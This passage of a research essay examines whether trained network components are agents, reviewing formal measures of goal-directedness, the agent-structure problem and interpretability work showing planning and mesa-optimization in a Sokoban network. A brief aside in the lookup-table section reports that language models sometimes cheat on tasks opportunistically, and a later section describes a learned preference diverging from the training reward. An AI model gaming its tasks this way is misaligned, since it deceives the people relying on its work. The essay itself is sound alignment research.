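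Butlin's restriction to whole systems might also have exceptions. Figdor notes that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto intended their 1981 model of learning from reward to apply both to adaptive systems and to the adaptive elements that make them up. A component might meet Butlin's conditions, with the rest of the network as its environment, if it had its own reward and its outputs affected its later inputs. Ordinary training doesn't give components their own rewards, because a single score for the whole network determines how every part changes.

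So even if the fourth hypothesis is true and S steers by a target of its own, S would be an agent by some of these criteria and not by others. Two researchers could agree on every detail of how S works and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

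## Can agency be measured, and does the measure apply to a component?

Some researchers have tried to replace the question "is it an agent?" with a calculation. They start from Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has goals if attributing goals to it helps us predict it. They mostly considered whole systems, such as a mouse or a game-playing program. To apply their methods to component S, we have to treat S's output as its choice, and the maze and the rest of the network as its environment.

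### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe any system in two ways. A device description lists which outputs follow which inputs. An agent description states a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would achieve it. If neither kind of description is favoured at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

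where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the outputs that occurred, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in the square ahead. The agent descriptions were four goals, one for each balloon, with some allowance for mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path well over 200 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The agent descriptions also made the path much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

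In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Orseau and colleagues scored each account by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's path, so lower is better. The device account scored 64.5, an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could change its goal scored 30.3. The triangle therefore counted as an agent only if the observer considered agents that could change goals.

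The method gives sensible answers in some familiar cases. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's motion better than the idea that it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is borderline, because its rule and its goal are about equally short. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, even when it plays without searching ahead. This is because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a device description, which would mostly be a list of weights.

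The AlphaGo example shows a problem for unexplained components, which is that our ignorance of how S works can count as evidence that S is an agent. While S is opaque, a list of weights may be the only device description anyone has, and almost any short goal that roughly fits will compare well with it. If someone later decodes S and finds a short rule, the probability that S is an agent will fall, although S hasn't changed. Orseau and colleagues accept this change, since they call the probability subjective and let it depend on what the observer knows.

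The observer can partly repair this problem by fixing the list of device descriptions in advance and including the kinds of mechanism that S might plausibly contain, such as lookup tables and distance maps. The observer should also penalize agent descriptions for the planning they take for granted. "Go to the magenta balloon" is short only because the observer already has a method for finding routes. Orseau and colleagues note that, under one way of weighting descriptions by length and computing time, everything could look like an agent without such a penalty. They suggest counting the length of the goal twice to compensate.

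### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it might wrongly attribute a purpose to a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm is one, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

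The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and the mouse should choose left. A mouse that switches after learning about the new ice passes the test.

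Kenton and colleagues can also test whether the mouse values something for its own sake. Suppose they make finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. They prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies the agents in a system and what they value. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agents always choose optimally and can find out about every change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition under the name "functional agency", which it distinguishes from experience.

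The test has trouble separating agent-like subsystems from other parts of a trained network. Suppose researchers swap two of S's outgoing connections, so that the output that used to send the network left now sends it right. S's weights are frozen, so it produces the same output as before and fails the test, even if it is a planner with a goal of its own. Further training might adapt S to the new wiring, but training would also change an edge detector if researchers reversed the effect of its output. If training counts as part of the system, almost every trained part therefore passes the test.

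Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat, together with the process that created it, as an agent. The thermostat would not adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, they count reinforcement learning as an agent but say that the frozen policy it produces generally isn't one. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That may be right, but it doesn't help us tell S from an edge detector, because the same process created both.

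Their definition can identify agents among the parts of a system if those parts have their own objectives. In an actor–critic system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic adapts if actions start to have different effects on the world, while the actor adapts only to what the critic predicts. Kenton and colleagues therefore count them as two agents with different objectives. They say a coarser diagram that omits these objectives and shows a single agent seeking reward is also accurate. So even in this favourable case, the number of agents depends on how much detail the diagram includes.

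One could make the test work for frozen components by showing the change in S's ordinary inputs. A new wall, for example, changes what a step to the right achieves, and the picture of the maze shows the wall. A planner should then choose a different route, but an edge detector's output would change too, because the picture contains new edges. Researchers would therefore have to judge whether the new output suits the new effects, which requires specifying what S is supposed to achieve. They would also have to decide whether the wall is a change in how the world works or just another input, and the definition gives no rule for this.

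### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues raise this last objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They describe the same mouse in two equivalent ways and show that Kenton's procedure finds an agent under only one description. They also think goal-directedness should be a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores a system by how much better a proposed goal predicts its choices than random guessing does.

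To calculate it, they first choose a utility function U, which says how good each outcome is. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of imaginary agents, from clumsy to perfect, that are no more predictable than their level of success requires. The score comes from whichever of them best predicts the real system:

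$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy and Π_U is the set of imaginary agents. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The units are nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

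Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and takes the path to the cheese with probability p. The imaginary agent that predicts it best also takes that path with probability p, so the score is

$$p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + \ln 2$$

For p = 0.75, this is −0.216 − 0.347 + 0.693, or about 0.13.

| How often the mouse takes the path to the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
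| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 75% of the time | 0.13 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, because the measure treats consistent failure as no more likely to be accidental than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of options, from ln 2 (0.69) for one choice between two options to 6.9 for one choice between 1,000. A component with many possible outputs could therefore outscore a simpler one without pursuing its goal more consistently.

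If researchers don't know the goal, they can search a range of utility functions for the one that scores highest. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid with a cliff along the top and wind blowing towards it. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the official one explained their behaviour better.

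### An edge detector with a perfect score

An edge detector can get the same score as the mouse. Suppose it outputs high or low, and the utility is 1 if the output correctly indicates whether there is an edge and 0 otherwise. A detector that is always right scores 0.69 for "report edges accurately", and one that is right 75% of the time scores 0.13. The calculation is the same because the detector matches its output to the presence of an edge in the same way that the mouse matches its turn to the position of the cheese.

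MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system whose output is completely determined by its input gets the maximum score for producing its own outputs, given a wide enough choice of utility functions. They therefore recommend measuring goals in terms of outcomes beyond the system's own actions. For the edge detector, a suitable outcome would be the label that the whole network gives the image. The detector's score then depends on how its output affects the label, and images that get the same label whatever the detector outputs contribute nothing. But training adjusted the detector to help the network give correct labels, so it would probably still score above zero for "make the label correct".

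S can also score higher for its immediate effects than for its real goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables account for the whole connection between a decision and a later outcome, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. Suppose the next layer's activations and the maze layout together account for the whole connection between S's output and where the network ends up. Then S would score at least as high for producing certain combinations of activations and layouts as for reaching the corner, even if it is a planner that aims for the corner.

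Researchers could improve the measure by comparing the goal with the best simple rule, as Orseau and colleagues do, instead of with random guessing. "High output where brightness changes sharply" predicts the edge detector as well as "wants to report edges" does, so the revised score is zero. Suppose that S, in mazes it never saw in training, picks the branch leading to the top-right corner at ten two-way forks in a row. The goal of reaching the corner predicts all ten choices. A memorised table with no entries for these mazes does no better than chance, so the goal outscores it by 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, or odds of about 1,000 to 1.

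However, the goal does no better than the simple rules if those rules include a distance map anchored to the corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internals could eventually work better than measuring its behaviour, but they considered that research too immature at the time.

The test needs the new mazes because "reach the exit" and "reach the corner" get the same score in the training mazes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which the system is observed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the environment.

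Moving the destination would also help distinguish a planner that serves the rest of the network from one with its own target. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when a system takes instructions, the measure has to consider outcomes and instructions together. Researchers can patch in different destinations and see where S steers. If S gets its destination from elsewhere in the network, it should score low for any particular square and high for "whichever square the network specified". If S has its own target, it should score high for the corner whatever destination they patch in.

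These tests are easier to run on S than on an animal, because researchers can force S to produce any output and record what the rest of the network does. But the measure assumes a finite set of options, and a component's output is usually many continuous numbers. Researchers would have to group the possible outputs into categories, and the score would depend on the grouping.

### Reading goal-directedness from activations

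Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute and can take a network's internals into account. They compare different ways in which a policy might have arisen. One is to pick a policy completely at random. Another is to assign random rewards throughout an environment and find a policy that does well. A third is to assign rewards to only a few situations, which they expect to favour policies that look further ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is how much more likely it is to arise in one of these ways than in a less demanding way, for example

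$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{rewards everywhere})}$$

Because this is hard to calculate directly, they generate equal numbers of examples of each kind and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from sparse rewards, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The first test of the method used random environments with ten states and four actions. The classifier had to distinguish optimal policies from random ones, and the most useful clue was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less often and visited states with more options.

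Xu and Rivera then tried something similar with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies further on maths problems, scoring some on every token and others on one random token in each text. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, then tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It rated the copies trained on one token as the most likely to have had sparse training, those trained on all tokens as the least likely, and those trained on ten tokens as in between.

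This shows that a classifier can detect traces of sparse training in models trained on other data, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. Both groups of models learned to predict text, and their outputs did not affect their next inputs, so sparse training did not particularly favour planning ahead. Scoring one token per text also gives a model much less information than scoring them all, so the classifier may have detected how much the extra training had changed the activations. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary and acknowledge that establishing which systems are goal-directed is hard.

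Researchers could give such a classifier only S's activations, but its labels would still describe how the whole network was trained. A maze network rewarded only at the exit has sparse rewards whether S is a table, a distance map or a planner. To distinguish these, researchers would need training examples with known answers, such as networks they had built to contain a planner or a table. They would then have to check that the classifier worked on kinds of network that were not in its training data.

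### Does the score describe the system or the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are variations on MacDermott's mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so we can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. The same is true if we replace the mouse with a stone that can't move, or the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that MacDermott's measure may already handle the stone, because it gives zero for any outcome that a system can't affect.

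These cases don't seem very damaging. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. If there is no cheese, a score of zero correctly indicates that the experiment can't show whether the mouse wants any. Researchers can add cheese and try again. Similarly, if every output of S leads the network to the same square, they should choose a different maze.

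The objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and no finite set of experiments can rule out every variation. The goal of S could be "reach the top-right corner", "reach the top-right corner within 100 steps", or any of endless others. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse can learn to search for cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow, so a probe for "cheese" might find nothing.

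Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals with probes. Researchers choose examples of goal-directed systems instead of defining a goal, and hope that the probe learns what the examples have in common, so the results depend on which examples they choose. Different systems can also pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The result is a fair warning about reading goals from raw weights, but the experiment didn't test activations, which Xu and Rivera used. Sorting points into groups, as the small networks did, also isn't a clear case of pursuing a goal.

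Another of their objections is weaker for a frozen component than for an animal. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and calculating a score quickly becomes impractical. The parts of a network adjust to one another in a somewhat similar way during training. Once training stops, researchers can treat the rest of the maze network as an ordinary environment, because it responds to S according to fixed rules.

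These scores do seem relative to a model, but they can still be useful. A mountain's height depends on whether we measure from sea level or from its base, and we can compare mountains as long as we say which we used. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. For S, researchers would need to state which units belong to it, how they grouped its outputs, which outcomes and simple rules they considered, and which mazes they used.

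Two teams that make the same choices should get about the same score, and the score can be used to make testable predictions. If assuming that S aims for the corner predicts its outputs much better than assuming it aims for the exit, in mazes where the two are far apart, S should also steer towards the corner in the next such maze. The experiment can't rule out every more detailed goal, but it can show whether S steers towards the corner or the exit, which is what the network's developers would need to know. It wouldn't establish whether to call S an agent, because none of these measures has a principled threshold for components, and drawing S's boundary differently could change the score.

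## Do networks that act like agents contain agent-like parts?

A network that reaches the exit of one unfamiliar maze after another behaves as if it knew where each move leads and compared the alternatives. But it may not have one part that stores this knowledge or another that does the comparing. *Agent-Structure Problem* (2026), a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic, usually one that includes some kind of search. If they must, researchers who saw a network behave well enough would know roughly what to look for inside it, even if nobody had managed to explain the network.

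### What would have to be inside

Scott Garrabrant raised the question in 2019, and *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) spelled out what would count as an answer. It would take a proof that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. It doesn't have to list every action and check each one. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries about the world. Both must be statistically separable from the rest of the system. For the search process, this means that its input goal and output plan must account for everything that links it to its surroundings, apart from random noise.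 This is a strong claim of separability, in the terms used earlier for modules.

For Wentworth, proving that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts does not count toward solving the problem. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem with a proof, but the LessWrong page still presented the problem as a question in March 2026.

A reply to Wentworth's post describes a planner that has no separate world model. It starts with a rough plan, samples many possible models of the world, checks how well each one fits the observations, adjusts the plan to suit each model in proportion to its fit, and repeats. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as a system that works out the best model first, but searching its memory would never reveal that model. The commenter concedes that this generally takes more computation, so efficient planners may keep a world model separate from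 the plan even if planners in general need not.

### Why a lookup table is not the end of the matter

The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists a move for every sequence of observations a system could receive. If the moves came from an expert planner, the table would behave exactly like the planner without modelling or searching anything.

Garrabrant's version of the problem allows for this by accepting an optimizer in the table's causal history, since something had to work out the entries. Every trained network meets that condition because training is itself a search, so the condition doesn't help us determine what component S contains.

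Size limits are more useful. Suppose a system receives one yes-or-no observation per step and chooses among four moves. After 26 steps there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible histories. At two bits per move, a lookup table needs 134 million bits for that step alone. The cheese-seeking maze network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million weights, or 112 million bits at 32 bits per weight. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) adds that efficient coding can shrink a table, but even a perfectly coded table grows with the number of its entries. A network of fixed size that does well in enough different situations can't be a plain table.

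S could still be something simple. In a maze without loops, a rule as short as "keep one hand on the wall" always leads to the exit, with no map and no search. So if the mazes are varied enough, the argument from size counts against S being a memorised table, but not against it being a distance map or a rule of thumb.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that sounds close to what Wentworth wanted. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

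The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. A goal can be a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

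$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent choices. Suppose that pushing a heavy door opens it 70% of the time, and that the door then swings shut. Researchers who have never seen the door tell the agent to either ring a bell and then open the door at most k times in 50 pushes, or clap and then open it more than k times. If k is 20, a competent agent claps, because more than 20 successes are very likely. If k is 45, it rings the bell. An ideal agent switches when k reaches 35, so the researchers can estimate the door's chance of opening as 35 out of 50, or 70%. This goal has a depth of 101, because each push involves two subgoals and the bell or clap is one more. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.07 at this depth and about 0.007 at a depth of 10,001.

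Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The assumption that the goals are deep matters, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it has to achieve with its next step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the agent's behaviour doesn't have to be deterministic. An agent that randomises still has to favour the easier option when the difference in difficulty is large enough. If δ is 0.2, for example,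 the agent must choose the easier option more than half the time once that option's chance of success exceeds 62.5%. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state, and to agents that can achieve far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

These are good reasons to expect versatile agents to contain information about how their world works, but not to expect a part that holds it. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, not its activations, and the theorem holds for any architecture. The same questions would extract the same probabilities from a giant table that listed an excellent move for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

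"World model" also has many meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. Wentworth wanted something narrower, a subsystem that a search process uses. We can learn less from the theorem about the maze network, which receives no instructions and was trained only to go to one place.

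### A table of small circuits

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, tries to explain why the language models of early 2026 didn't seem to be almost uncontrollable optimizers, as its author would have predicted in 2019 for systems that capable. It proposes that a language model resembles a giant table whose entries are small circuits rather than answers. The model selects circuits that suit the current text, each circuit does a few steps of work, and one circuit's output can become another's input. Because circuits share units, the model can store far more circuits than it has units. The author's "extremely speculative" guess is that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

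This avoids the objection about size. A table of the sums of two ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ rows, while a single addition circuit can compute every one.

The evidence in the post is mostly impressions. Models often try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failure to form a complicated new one. When they cheat on a task, the cheating looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. A poor planner might behave the same way, so this only weakly favours circuits over planning. The impressions also date from models available in early 2026. The author gives 55% to "LLMs are agents" and 45% to "LLMs are stochastic parrots", and admits that long written reasoning might make this framing irrelevant.

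Several replies accept the description but not the conclusions. One points out that shallow circuits can combine into almost any program, as logic gates can. Another says that human thinking also relies on crude mechanisms that accomplish impressive things together. Both points seem right about agency. Homuncular functionalists expect an intelligent system to consist of unintelligent parts, so finding that every part of a model is shallow wouldn't show that the model is not an agent, though it would make it less likely that any single circuit is one.

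The post is also compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. As another commenter observes, many shallow circuits could together encode a world model. The model would be real in the sense that someone could extract it, but it would be spread over so many parts that no search for a "world-model module" would succeed.

A similarly named essay, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), concerns behaviour instead of mechanism. Its theory is that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a model should have more trouble than a person with chess with a few rules changed. Failure on the altered game would be evidence against a general planner, but it wouldn't show that the model had no planner, because a planner with the old rules built into its world model would also fail.

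### Reading plans in a Sokoban network

The arguments so far try to infer structure from behaviour. Researchers who study the puzzle game Sokoban have looked for the structure directly, as some earlier work had done in other networks. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind language models, perform linear regression on examples in their input. Given the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), such a network would in effect fit the line y = 2x + 1 and use it to make the next prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this would make the network a mesa-optimizer, since it minimises an error, but it would not behave like an agent. Fitting a line involves no choice of actions. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead, but they did not investigate whether it could plan more generally.

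Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a game-playing network plans. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The network is "model-free", meaning that its developers gave it no explicit model of the game. It learned from reward alone, over 250 million moves.

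Planning ahead matters in Sokoban because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner may stay there for good. The network has three layers, each with 32 channels, so each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe for one square received only that square's 32 activations in one layer, which limited how much of the answer the probe itself could compute. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations. When the team drew the answers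 as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets, though some had gaps.

The paths also changed as the network ran. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the paths grew forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places at once. Sometimes a direct route to a target appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route turned out to be impossible. These examples were selected, so a broader measurement is more persuasive. In 1,000 games, the team made the network wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the probes got better at predicting what it would later do, as expected if it was refining a plan.

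To test whether the paths affected behaviour, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network took the short route. The team then added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the team made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

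| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, random edits | Box takes the long route | Same, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets of random directions. Disturbing the short route seems to be enough to steer the network away from it some of the time. The probes' directions worked much better except for boxes in the first layer, where the difference was smaller. In the examples that the team examined, the edits also changed the plan that the probes could read, not just the next move.

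Bush and colleagues also tested the network at many points in the first 50 million moves of its training. It began to benefit reliably from extra computation only once the probes could decode its plans well from the last layer. This is a correlation, but we wouldn't expect it if the network were following an ordinary rule of thumb.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained network with the same architecture, and explained how it makes its plans as well as reading them. They found many channels, which they call path channels, that can be read directly, without a probe. A high value in a "box-right" channel at a given square means that the player will push any box that reaches that square to the right. If a box has to move two squares down and then two squares right, the box-down channels have high values on the first two squares of its route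 and the box-right channels have high values on the next two.

Some path channels represent the next few moves, and others represent moves more than ten steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. In that case, a long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has crossed, then passes it to a short-term channel.

The plan comes from the weights between channels. The relevant weights form kernels, small grids that calculate each square's new value from the values on the squares around it, in the same way everywhere on the board. The process has several steps, which overlap in practice:

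- Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player. These are the first pieces of a path.
- Extension kernels lengthen each piece by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some continue in the same direction and weaker ones turn a corner, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
- Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stops a path from growing through them.
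- The extension kernels carry these negative values back along a path that has hit an obstacle. This erases its last few steps and lets another path grow instead.
- Where two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the short-term channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

A further set of channels extracts the next move from the winning plan and sends it to the output.

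The team tested this account by changing the network. They built a level with two equally good routes and removed the weights through which the box-down and box-right channels suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, reasoning that stronger kernels could sustain longer paths. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 level. Someone who didn't understand the kernels would be unlikely to think of that change.

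The earlier probe for the player's movements had partly picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan, but in another test the probe for boxes did almost as well as the box channels themselves. Editing the box channels changed the network's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, and editing along the probe's direction did so in 82.5%. So the box probe had mostly picked up the channels that carry the plan. Bush and colleagues used similar probes, but their work doesn't depend on the one for the player's movements.

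Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail and found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others. They couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels.

This is good evidence that the network plans, and better evidence than behaviour could provide that it doesn't just use a distance map. A distance map gives each square a number, so it can't record that one box will cross a square going down and another will cross it later going right. It also wouldn't need to erase part of a route. The network does share one feature with a distance map, which is that values spread backwards from the targets.

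The network is also relevant to Wentworth's question, because its world model and its search are hard to separate. The extension kernels encode where a push will move a box, so they are part of a model of the game, but they also extend the plan. No subsystem predicts the result of a push and passes it to a separate planner. This arrangement differs from the one in the reply to Wentworth's post, but in both cases someone who looked for two modules joined only by queries and answers would miss the planner. The range of goals is also narrow. The kernels can find ways to get boxes onto targets, but there is no evidence that they could accept a goal such as leaving every box where it is.

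### Is it an agentic mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They point to its planning process and what they call a learned value function, in which the values in the path channels indicate how good a particular move is from a particular square.

The evidence supports the planning half of the claim well. The network constructs candidate paths, discards those that fail and acts on one that succeeds. However, the definition by Hubinger and colleagues also requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. The network does this for part of its objective, because some channels mark where the targets are and the paths grow from those locations. But it doesn't explicitly represent its preference for short paths. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1 points, yet the path channels don't encode how long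 a path is. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short path usually connects a box to a target before a long one does, and the network tends to choose whichever connects first. The team used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes.

The network's objective is partly explicit and partly a side effect of how its search works. Whether that is explicit enough depends on the definition, so more experiments on this network won't settle it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the departure from the training reward as benign, but it is still a clear example of a learned preference that matches the reward in ordinary cases through a different mechanism and diverges from it when someone interferes.

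The claim also concerns the network as a whole. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer that way, and the mechanism would be hard to isolate in one part of the network. Path channels make up 59 of the 96 channels and occur in all three layers, while other channels supply the targets and turn the plan into a move. A subsystem made up of only the path channels would hold plans but lack the information about what the plans are for.

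### Planning in language models

There is less comparable evidence about language models. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced many small mechanisms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the resulting explanations rest on measured effects and hold only for the prompt studied, while an explanation of a kernel applies to every board. They consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal.

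A language model can plan in its text as well as in its activations. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which identifies and corrects its own mistakes in its written reasoning. This resembles evaluating and revising a plan. But the whole model produces each word, so the written reasoning is evidence about the model together with its text, not about whether some component does the planning.

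The number of layers limits how much planning a model can do inside its activations. The lookup-table post argues that a general search needs many consecutive steps, and that a language model has to pass its progress along one word at a time, with each word carrying about ten bits. Commenters reply that this overlooks attention. If a model makes a decision in an early layer while processing one word, later layers can read that decision directly while processing later words. Attention can carry much more than ten bits this way, but only from earlier layers to later ones. To return to an early layer, the information has to go through the text.

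The Sokoban network can plan with only nine layers' worth of computation per move because each layer keeps its activations for the next run and the last layer feeds back into the first. This lets it keep extending a path for as long as it runs. A language model with around a hundred layers could do a lot of search within them, but it couldn't repeat the Sokoban procedure indefinitely without writing intermediate text. Shallow circuits are therefore weaker evidence against planning than the post suggests. A long plan is also more likely to leave a visible trace in a language model, through the text it writes, than in the Sokoban network.

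### A planner need not have a goal

Even a complete answer to the agent-structure problem would leave open whether capable agents contain parts with their own goals. Wentworth's search process receives its goal from outside and returns a plan. Proving that every capable agent contains such a process would only establish that each contains a planner with no goal of its own, like the version of S that gets its destination from elsewhere in the network.

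The Sokoban planner fits that description. It extends paths from wherever the targets are in each level, and it serves the whole network's policy of getting boxes onto targets. If anything here can be said to have a goal, the best candidate is the whole network.

When two routes suppress each other until one wins, the network is comparing options, as one would expect of a single planner. This contest is one of two features that might suggest the network contains subagents, each pushing its own plan. But the routes are only patterns of activation, which last until the player carries them out or the network erases them. The same kernels produce both routes, both routes lead to a target, and nothing about a route adjusts to help it win.

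The other feature is a mismatch between the part of the network that chooses moves and the part that estimates how much reward it will get. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably makes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate depends on a plan's length, while the choice between plans does not. The two parts would then compute different things, but they never compete for control because the estimate doesn't select any moves.

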